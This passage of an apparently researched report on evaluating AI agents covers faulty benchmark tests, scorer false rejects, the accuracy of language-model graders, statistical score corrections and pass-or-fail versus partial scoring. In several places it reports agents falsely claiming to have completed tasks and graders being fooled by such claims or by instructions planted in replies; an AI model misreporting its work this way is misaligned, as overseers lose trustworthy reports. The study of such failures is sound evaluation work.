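OpenAI's 2026 audit looked for the opposite error. It covered 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in its 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 59.4% of the problems they found serious faults in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. In a problem from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A solution that uses any other name fails before the tests have checked what it does.
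- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't request. A problem from the mathematics project sympy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

These shares amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share is probably lower among the problems OpenAI didn't audit, because the company chose to audit those that o3 kept failing. All 500 problems had already been through the three-engineer review, and Zhu and colleagues had given the benchmark its point for item O.d.1, which covers verified tests. Evidently, even having three people review each problem doesn't guarantee fair tests.

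Unfair tests also favour models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that worked only from the description would probably have failed, so the false-reject rate depended on what each model had memorised. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

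METR found far fewer false rejects. Its maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and judged solutions to only one problem valid. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted problems whose tests had actually rejected a solution that a maintainer would accept. METR's maintainers were strict, as their treatment of human work shows, and they came from only three of the 12 projects, with neither pylint nor sympy among the three. With only 27 problems, the true share with false rejects could be as high as 18%. METR's figure is therefore weak evidence that the tests are fair, and OpenAI's examples show that some are not.

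#### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer study. After a review by AI agents, a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

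As before, the faults included overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements, but some tests also checked too little. The engineers chose too little checking as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. This suggests that AI reviewers may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out than what it wrongly requires.

The best models had already reached 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have been passing many of the broken ones. Some tests presumably let incomplete work through, and sometimes the models may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. The faults in SWE-bench Pro can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and subtracting the broken tasks from the total wouldn't correct the scores.

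According to OpenAI, much of the trouble arises because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to judge every possible solution to a written problem. The company now hopes that experienced developers will build benchmarks specifically for testing models. It also points to its own GDPval, in which trained people grade the work as a whole, a method that AISI's standard would exclude.

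### An audit of 150 failed runs

Programming tasks come with tests that somebody wrote for a real purpose, but for agents that operate websites and desktop software, benchmark builders usually have to write the checks themselves. Dong and colleagues examined how often such checks wrongly record a fail. In July 2026 they drew 158 failed runs by different agents from public records of five benchmarks. They used eight of the runs to calibrate their labels and audited the other 150.

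Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, each reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. They judged whether the agent had really failed, the scorer had rejected good work, the task was broken, or the record was too unclear to tell. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing each other's labels or the models'. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure, plus 30 on which they had agreed. The human judgements decided the final verdicts for these 104 runs, by majority vote where the groups differed. The other 46 runs kept the verdict the models had agreed on.

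| Benchmark | What the scorer checks | Fails audited | False rejects | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
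| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In total, 15.3% of the fails were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), 10.7% because of false rejects and 4.7% because of broken tasks. In most of the remaining runs (122), the agent had actually failed.

The errors differed by benchmark. OSWorld's state checks rejected solutions that reached the goal in a way the builders hadn't expected. WebArena's errors came from text matching, which in one case failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to keep bots out.

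WorkArena is the exception. Its tasks take place in a single business application and its scorer checks particular records and fields, which may leave less room for unexpected solutions than a whole desktop does. But 24 runs are too few to show that the scorer is error-free. The 95% interval includes false-reject rates of up to almost 14%, close to OSWorld's rate of 14%.

The overall figure also depends on who judges the runs and what evidence they see. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. These runs were harder than average because they included all the cases where the models disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false rejects instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An evaluator who keeps only text logs may therefore miss around 40% of a scorer's false rejects.

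Dong and colleagues conclude that a scorer should check exactly what the task requires. Extra checks can cause it to reject good work, while missing checks let it reward agents that ignored part of the instructions, for example by using a different program from the one specified. They advise builders to test each scorer on both acceptable and unacceptable work, and to publish its rate of false rejects.

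The 15.3% is a share of fails, not of all runs, so its effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. If an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of its fails are false rejects, it actually completed about 46% of the tasks. This estimate assumes that none of the agent's passes are false accepts, which an audit of fails can't check.

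## When may a language model do the grading?

A language model can recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording, so it would probably have accepted the five book recommendations that WebArena's text matching rejected. The same flexibility can also lead it to accept wrong answers. Black and colleagues recommend model graders only for matching an answer to a known correct one. They discourage other uses, such as numerical ratings, because of "known accuracy and bias issues".

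### One answer, graded both ways

One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. One agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8.

A builder who follows the UK advice gives the grader the question, the stored answer and the agent's reply, and asks whether the two answers agree. The correct verdict is no, because 45 and 8 add up to 53, which anyone can check. A builder who wants a rating might instead give the grader only the question and the reply, and ask for a score from 1 to 10. The reply could easily get an 8 because it is clear and covers both parts of the journey. The prompt wouldn't show that the total is ten minutes short, and the builder would still have to decide whether 8 is a pass.

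Matching a reply to a stored answer is the easier job, but WebArena's grader still marked a wrong reply as correct. It also accepted an empty reply on questions whose correct answer was "N/A", so an agent that did nothing could pass them. According to Zhu and colleagues, WebArena used this grader without validating its accuracy or consistency. They estimate that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. A blog post about their paper, ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives the range as 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Both ranges include errors from substring matching, so the grader's share is unknown.

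### Do the documents conflict?

Zhu and colleagues set the same evidence requirements for model graders whatever job they do. Item O.c.1 of their checklist requires evidence that a grader is accurate, agrees with people and gives the same verdict when it grades the same work again. Under O.c.2, the grader must also resist manipulation, such as instructions to the grader in an agent's reply. A grader that rates reports from 1 to 10 could satisfy both items.

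The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts model graders for answers that no program can verify, if they use a detailed rubric that lists what an answer must contain to earn each score. Its general rule about checking automatic scores against human judgements also applies to model graders, and it suggests using several graders or rubrics and measuring how far they agree. Inspect Evals is the most favourable to model graders, preferring them to substring matching for natural language.

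AISI has used the kind of rating that its standard discourages. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes tests in which a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure, such as making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. Many plans could work, so there is no stored answer to match. Experts write a rubric with requirements for each score from 0 to 10, and a model grader works up through the levels until the plan fails a requirement. A score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible. The grader marks each plan ten times, and AISI reports the median.

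Experts then regraded a small sample of the petunia plans that the grader had judged feasible. Keeping strictly to the rubric, they lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. A common fault was to propose a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, when the rubric required a specific one. Some of the lowered scores may still have been 5 or more, so fewer than 70% of the plans may have been false accepts. Taking the median of ten scores for each plan didn't prevent the problem, because a median removes the occasional odd score but not leniency that affects all ten.

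Much of the apparent conflict arises because the documents cover different kinds of task. AISI's standard is for tests of autonomous action, which often end in a file, a password or a short answer that the test's builder can check against a stored one. The long-form tasks and most of the Network's advice concern text. But some agentic tasks end in a research report or a plan, and the advice on grading these does conflict. Black and colleagues discourage using a model, while Zhu and colleagues allow it if there is evidence that the grader works.

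They also disagree about simple matching. Black and colleagues don't ask for a comparison with human labels when a model matches answers, so WebArena's grader would have followed their UK advice while failing O.c.1. Zhu and colleagues have the better rule, since the grader made mistakes in matching answers, which the UK advice permits a model to do. Read literally, that advice also discourages asking a model yes-or-no questions about a run, such as whether the agent placed the order. Many newer graders ask such questions, and some are quite accurate.

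### How accurate are model graders on agents' work?

Judging a whole run is harder than matching an answer, because the grader has to work out what happened from a log of actions, text and screenshots. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks and compared twelve model graders with the experts. At least 30% of every model grader's passes were wrong. The benchmarks' own scoring rules were wrong in 16% of their passes, but they passed only 56% of the successful runs. The model grader with the lowest share of wrong passes, built on GPT-4o, passed 83% of the successful runs.

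The two kinds of scorer therefore tended to err in opposite directions. The success rates on WebArena show the effect.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | WebArena's own scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

About a fifth of the passes from WebArena's own scoring were false accepts, but false rejects outnumbered them, so its scores were much too low overall. The low scores are therefore compatible with the overestimate that Zhu and colleagues found. Both automatic methods put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The model grader added 19 points to Qwen2.5-VL's score but only 5 to Llama 3.3's, so its errors didn't cancel out in comparisons between agents.

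Newer graders can do better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six grading methods, each with five models, on 931 runs by agents operating phones. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The people who labelled the runs agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so some runs were hard even for people to judge. The most accurate grader, also one of the simplest, received the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots. Showing it only the last screenshot lowered its accuracy by 2 to 7 points, depending on the model.

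Model graders still perform poorly in some settings. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a model grading computer and phone use was right about 72 to 78% of the time and passed 15 to 28% of the runs that had failed.

#### Why they accept failed work

Lù and colleagues found that graders often accept an agent's own account of what it did. In one run, an agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the grader agreed. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only found the cereal and put it in the basket, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it.

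*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five graders for this weakness by having them distinguish real successes from runs that only appeared successful. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, no grader scored above 0.65, even when given the full specification of the correct result. On this scale, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On another benchmark, AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing message, the graders treated a long series of software calls as a sign of success, whether or not any of the calls had changed anything.

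Screenshots can also hide the fault. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The result looks almost right on screen, but a program that reads the file can detect the error. The paper's scoring programs agreed with people on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while a model grader agreed with them on 95. The comparison leaves out tasks that the programs couldn't fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

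A person may need to use the software to see whether it works. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, people could judge 261 of 300 test results from screenshots, and the automatic grader gave the same score on 95.0% of these. For the other 39, people had to inspect the live application, and the grader matched their score only 38.5% of the time.

#### Narrow questions and broad ones

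A high rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If 90% of runs are failures, a grader that fails every run agrees 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, as it is for this grader.

Language models tend to grade well when asked specific questions about a run. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on users' personal preferences, reports a kappa of 0.89 for individual rubric criteria across 100 runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which gave its grader a list of what to look for at each stage of a task, reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, though from only 20 samples with 73 stages in total.

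Broader judgements are less reliable. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had agents explain how parts of a neural network work. Agreement between model and human graders (kappa) was 0.86 on the accuracy of the results but 0.48 on the soundness of the agent's plan for testing its explanation. People also agreed less with one another about the plans, so part of the difficulty is that plans are harder to judge.

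The drawback of splitting a task into narrow questions is that an error on any one of them can change the final verdict. In the *OpenComputer* comparison, the model grader agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checks but on only 79% of whole tasks. With about seven checks per task, a grader making independent errors would have got every check right on only about 57% of tasks, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks or have often left the verdict unchanged.

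A model's numerical ratings can follow human ratings closely. In *VeriWeb* (2025), a model and human annotators scored 50 answers from 0 to 10, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. This is some evidence against a blanket rule against such ratings, but it doesn't establish that they can reliably separate passes from failures. A grader that gave every answer two points too many would still correlate perfectly with human ratings. *VeriWeb* also found the weakest agreement among middling answers, where a builder would probably set the pass mark.

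Ratings and verdicts can also depend on features unrelated to quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that model graders favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers written by the same model. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure such biases. Its statistical model predicts each score from whether the grader is a person or a language model and from properties of the work, such as its length. If extra length raises a language model's scores more than it raises people's, the difference is an estimate of the language model's bias towards long answers.

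#### What better design can do

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from redesigning a grader for web tasks. Of the older graders, WebVoyager wrongly passed at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%. The new grader wrongly passed 1 to 8%, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

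The grader writes its rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run, because a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to fit the requirements to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole run for each requirement. It scores the run once with the screenshots and once without them, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support. Rosset and colleagues also had to remove requirements that the model invented, because these caused false rejects. They ran 32 experiments over three weeks and measured their progress against human labels throughout.

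*VeriCUA* inspects the application before writing checks for it. This cut the false-accept rate on OSWorld from 28% to 14%. But *VeriCUA* reached a verdict on only 78% of the runs, so an evaluator would have to count the rest as fails or grade them another way.

A model can help find faults in a scoring program even when it isn't accurate enough to produce the score itself. Wei and colleagues had a model grade 450 practice runs, and it disagreed with their scoring programs on 159 of them. The program was at fault in 76 of those cases, and an automated process repaired 68 of the faults. On the separate set of 120 tasks, agreement between the programs and people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. A builder who follows the UK advice could use a model this way and still leave the score to a program.

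A grader that agrees well with people on some agents and tasks may not do so on new ones. According to Rosset and colleagues, WebVoyager's grader originally agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, as often as people agreed with one another. Its false-accept rate of at least 45% was measured later, on different runs and with a different underlying model. Evaluators therefore need to check a grader on the agents and tasks they are testing.

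### Checking a grader and correcting its score

When evaluators use a model grader to compare systems, Inspect Evals advises them to start with 50 to 100 labels from people or from a stronger grader. Labels from a stronger grader cost less than human labels, but the stronger grader may make the same errors as the weaker one. In *iPrefBench*, for example, two graders agreed on 95.9% of criteria, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

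Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and the model grader passes 600 of them. The evaluator picks 80 runs at random, from the passes and fails together, and has people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts. The results might be:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accomplished | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Task not accomplished | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of accomplished tasks that it passes, 38 out of 40, or 0.95. Its *specificity* is the share of unaccomplished tasks that it fails, 32 out of 40, or 0.80. The evaluator needs labels from both groups. AISI checked only the petunia plans that the grader had judged feasible, so it could find false accepts but could not tell how many good plans the grader had rejected.

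In the earlier formula for a reported pass rate, sensitivity is 1 − *r* and specificity is 1 − *a*. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend therefore becomes:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

The agent therefore succeeded on about 53% of its runs, not 60%. This corrects only the total and doesn't show which of the 600 passes were wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for agents that handle customers' transactions, argues that evaluators should use measured error rates to correct the reported score, not just publish the rates beside it.

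#### Why ordinary error bars miss the problem

The usual 95% interval for 600 passes in 1,000 runs is 0.57 to 0.63, which excludes the corrected estimate of 0.53. The interval accounts for chance variation in which runs the evaluator observed, but it is calculated as if every verdict were correct. Collecting 10,000 runs with the same pass rate would narrow it to 0.59 to 0.61 without correcting the grading errors.

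The formula that Lee and colleagues use also allows for uncertainty in the 80 human labels, and gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.64. The labels alone give a success rate of 0.50, with an interval of about 0.39 to 0.61, so the 1,000 automatic verdicts add very little precision in this example.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, can give a more precise estimate from the same labels. The International Network lists it as a technique evaluators may consider. The evaluator takes the grader's pass rate on all the runs and adjusts it by the grader's average error on the labelled ones. In the example, the grader passed 46 of the 80 labelled runs while people passed 40, so its pass rate was 7.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the grader's 60% pass rate on all the runs gives 52.5%, with an interval of about 44% to 61%.

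Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refined version called PPI++:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled runs + *λ* × (grader's pass rate on all runs − grader's pass rate on the labelled runs)

With *λ* = 1, this is the calculation above, 0.50 + (0.60 − 0.575) = 0.525. PPI++ chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, *λ* falls to about zero and the estimate depends on the labels alone.

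#### When a correction fails

Both methods depend on how the evaluator chose the labelled runs. If these came mostly from easy tasks, prediction-powered inference can give a biased result. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works in that case if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on easy and hard tasks. That may not hold, since a failure on a hard task may be less obvious.

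Sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1, measures the grader's quality, and is 0.75 in the example. The correction divides by this number, so a weak grader makes the result unstable. If the number were 0.10, an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by ten points. Fiedler finds that PPI++ handles weak graders better, but it needs a separate set of labels for each model under test.

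Measuring the grader's error rates on one agent's runs and reusing them for another halves the labelling work, but it can make equally good agents look different. Suppose two agents both succeed half the time, but the second describes its failures so convincingly that the grader's specificity drops from 0.80 to 0.60. With a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, the grader passes 57.5% of the first agent's runs and 67.5% of the second's. Correcting both with the error rates from the first agent's runs gives 50% and 63%, so the second agent looks 13 points better.

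Fiedler found a similar failure with real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the quality measure for one grader was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Sharing labels between models in such a case can reverse the result. In one comparison, the corrected estimate put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the grader's quality separately for each model before sharing labels.

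A random sample of ordinary runs may also contain few attempts to mislead the grader, so a high score on O.c.1 doesn't satisfy O.c.2. A builder can test for manipulation by submitting runs designed to fool the grader, such as one where the agent ends by reporting success although the database is unchanged. The empty reply that WebArena's grader accepted would be another easy test.

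## Should the main score be pass or fail?

Black and colleagues recommend a binary main score, so that each sample ends in a pass or a fail. Beside it they recommend auxiliary scorers that carry more information, such as how far the agent got. Inspect Evals has a different rule, under which the main score takes whatever form the outcome takes:

- A *binary* score is a success or a failure, with nothing in between.
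- A *discrete* score counts steps, such as how many of five the agent finished.
- A *continuous* score can take practically any value, such as the speed of a program.

If the task is to make a program faster, a builder who follows Inspect Evals reports the speed-up, while one who follows the UK advice decides what speed-up counts as a pass and reports the actual speed-up as an auxiliary score.

### What a pass rate has in its favour

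A pass rate is easier to interpret than an average partial score, though Black and colleagues don't argue for binary scoring. A pass rate of 60% means that the agent finished 60 tasks in 100. An average partial score of 60% could mean the same, or it could mean that the agent got 60% of the way through every task and finished none. A builder also needs pass-or-fail verdicts to measure a scorer's false accepts and false rejects.

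Partial credit also requires more decisions. A program can count completed checks, which avoids the numerical model ratings that Black and colleagues discourage, but somebody has to choose the checks and their weights. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, averages 27.25 checks per task, or about 2,900 in all. The resulting scores can be surprising. In one run described in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), an agent's final folder held all five named PDFs, yet the attempt earned only 10%. The comparison was about how the agent chose and verified its source documents, so the right file names were presumably worth little.

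The standard error of a pass rate is also simple to calculate. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* samples, it is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For 50 passes in 100 samples this is 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. A reader can work this out from the pass rate and the number of samples, whereas the error of an average partial score also depends on how widely the individual scores vary. However, that error is never larger than the error of a pass rate with the same average.

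Some measures require a success threshold. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length and finds where it crosses 50%. Each run must therefore count as a success or a failure, even on tasks with continuous scores. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR sets the threshold for most of these tasks at the target score that human testers were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research-engineering tasks, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so many of those people would have failed.

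### What a zero hides

If one agent completes 10% of a task and another completes 90%, a binary score gives both zero. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how common partial progress is on hard tasks. It tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks and scored each run as a weighted average of subtask scores from 0 to 1. A run passed if it scored at least 0.95. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed and 241 scored below 0.05. The remaining 491, or 62.8%, made some progress that a pass rate would not show.

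When Li and colleagues required a perfect score, ten of the 17 models tied at zero. Average scores separated tied models, though not always convincingly. For example, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 each passed one task when the threshold was 0.95. Their average scores were 0.27 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 46 tasks.

Pass rates can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an agent must complete all 32 steps of a task to pass, and its chance of completing each step is the same and independent of the others. At 90% per step, it passes 3% of the time. At 95% it passes 19% of the time, and at 99% it passes 72% of the time.

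UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a pass rate of zero, like every earlier model, but averaged 16 steps, half the attack. AISI later used average steps to show that GLM-5.2 gets about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. Pass rates could hardly have supported that comparison, since Opus 4.5 had never finished. On Zero Energy, the harder network, the pass rate went from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Those rates don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was stopped at the first obstacle or the last.

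Research engineering tasks may have no point at which the work is complete. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines AI research and development tasks in which agents receive scores from 0 to 1 for successive saved versions of their work. The analysis drops versions that only tidied the records but keeps those that failed to run or undid earlier changes. Readers can therefore distinguish an agent that improved steadily from one that did its best work early and then made it worse.

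### Partial progress is not a finished task

Partial credit has the opposite weakness, because it can make agents look closer to finishing than they are. These are the results on OSWorld 2.0 for the three models that could send several actions at once:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

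Opus 4.7 is ahead of GPT-5.5 on completed tasks and slightly behind on partial credit. This reversal is weak evidence of a real difference between the models, because the gap in completion rates is 5.2 points and its standard error with 108 tasks is about 5 points if the results are independent. The difference between completion rates and partial scores is much too large to be chance. None of the models compared completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

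Completion also separated the top models better here. Opus 4.8 completed over 50% more tasks than GPT-5.5, but its partial score was only about 10% higher. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where most models completed no tasks, partial credit was more informative. The more useful measure therefore depends on how hard the tasks are for the models being compared, which is a good reason to report both. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives both for three sizes of an agent. Before extra training on long tasks, their partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 were all between 24.2% and 30.6%, while their completion rates ranged from 0.9% (about one task) to 9.3%. The training raised both measures for all three, and the largest agent then completed 27.3% of the tasks.

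The value of partial progress also depends on the task. An agent that fills in an expense claim but doesn't submit it gets nobody reimbursed, so average progress on expense claims isn't informative about usefulness. An attacker who steals passwords has already done harm even without reaching the database, so the average number of steps completed is informative about danger. But steps aren't equal units. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones and scores progress by those, which can give a different fraction for the same run.

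Some requirements shouldn't earn partial credit. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 tasks, multiplies each agent's score by a safety factor, which is zero if the agent took a forbidden action, so an agent can't make up for breaking such a rule by doing the rest of the task well. OSWorld 2.0 was also checked for easy ways to earn credit. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scorer checks only the places along the way, a driving route could earn points.

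### Where to put the pass mark

Turning a partial score into a pass or fail requires a pass mark, and where it is set can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose two agents each try ten times to enter 100 expense claims into a database. Agent A enters 92 correctly every time. Agent B enters all 100 correctly in five attempts and 60 in the other five.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
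| Average score | 92% | 80% |
| Passes with a pass mark of 90 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Passes with a pass mark of 95 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Raising the pass mark from 90 to 95 puts B ahead although neither agent's work has changed, so a builder who sets the mark after seeing the results can choose the winner. If a clerk will check every claim anyway, A is better, because it leaves 8 errors per batch and B leaves 20 on average. If only a perfect batch is acceptable, A is useless and B works half the time, provided someone can tell which of its batches are perfect.

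Pass marks vary a lot in practice. Claw-Eval (Ye and colleagues) counts a run as a pass if it scores above 0.75, while Li and colleagues require 0.95. Li and colleagues counted 90 runs between those two marks, so Claw-Eval's mark would have raised their passes from 50 to about 140. Kimi K2.6, one of the models they tested, passed no tasks but reached 0.94 on its best run. When a perfect score was required, the leading model, Grok 4.5, passed 9 tasks instead of 13. Even a perfect-score rule involves some choice, because some subtasks give full credit to any result within a set tolerance. Binary scoring therefore needs fewer judgements than partial credit, but each one can have a larger effect on the results.

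### Splitting a long task

If an agent gets stuck before the later steps, neither a pass rate nor partial credit shows whether it could have done them. Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so AISI cautioned that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking these systems.

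Subtasks address this problem. For long evaluations made up of several independent steps, Black and colleagues suggest making each significant step a subtask that works as its own small evaluation, and also including a single end-to-end task. A subtask that began inside Cooling Tower's control systems would have tested the skill that the full attack never reached.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's success rate on a whole task with its success rates on the separate stages. The evaluator divides the task into stages in advance, such as finding a bug, changing the data model, updating the programming interface and passing the final tests. The agent starts each stage from a checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete. If working through the whole task made no difference, the end-to-end success rate would be the product of the stage rates, which is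 66% for four stages at 90% each. If the agent finishes the whole task only 40% of the time, the 26-point shortfall comes from something the separate stages don't test, perhaps the difficulty of building on its own untidy work.

The calculation assumes a fixed path on which every stage is necessary, but many tasks can be completed in several good ways. For this reason, OSWorld 2.0 checks only the final state and doesn't require agents to reach its checkpoints in a particular order. Subtasks also reveal part of the plan, since an agent that starts at stage three doesn't have to work out that stages one and two were needed. Good results on subtasks therefore can't replace the end-to-end score.

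### What a pass means when there are several runs

Agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. Even so, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run, and few state how many runs they used.

With several runs there are two further ways to define success. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get it right every time. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

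pass@k = 1 − (1−*p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but it succeeds on all eight only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17).

An evaluator can estimate pass^2 and pass@2 from the same runs. If an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to pick two of the runs. Both runs pass in 28 of these pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Both fail in only one pair, so at least one run passes in the other 44, and the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

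The 17% applies only if the runs are independent and every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest also averages 80%, but its pass^8 is 80%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that variation shared between runs can raise pass^k above *p*^*k* but never lower it below. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it succeeded on 61% of single runs and on all eight runs for 25% of tasks. Independent runs with a 61% success rate on every task would have given about 2%, so many of GPT-4o's failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. The paper labels the 25% "pass@8", although it means success on all eight runs, and this mix-up matters because the two measures can differ widely.

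METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar pattern in METR's own results from six runs per task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. METR also publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which would need many more tasks and be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

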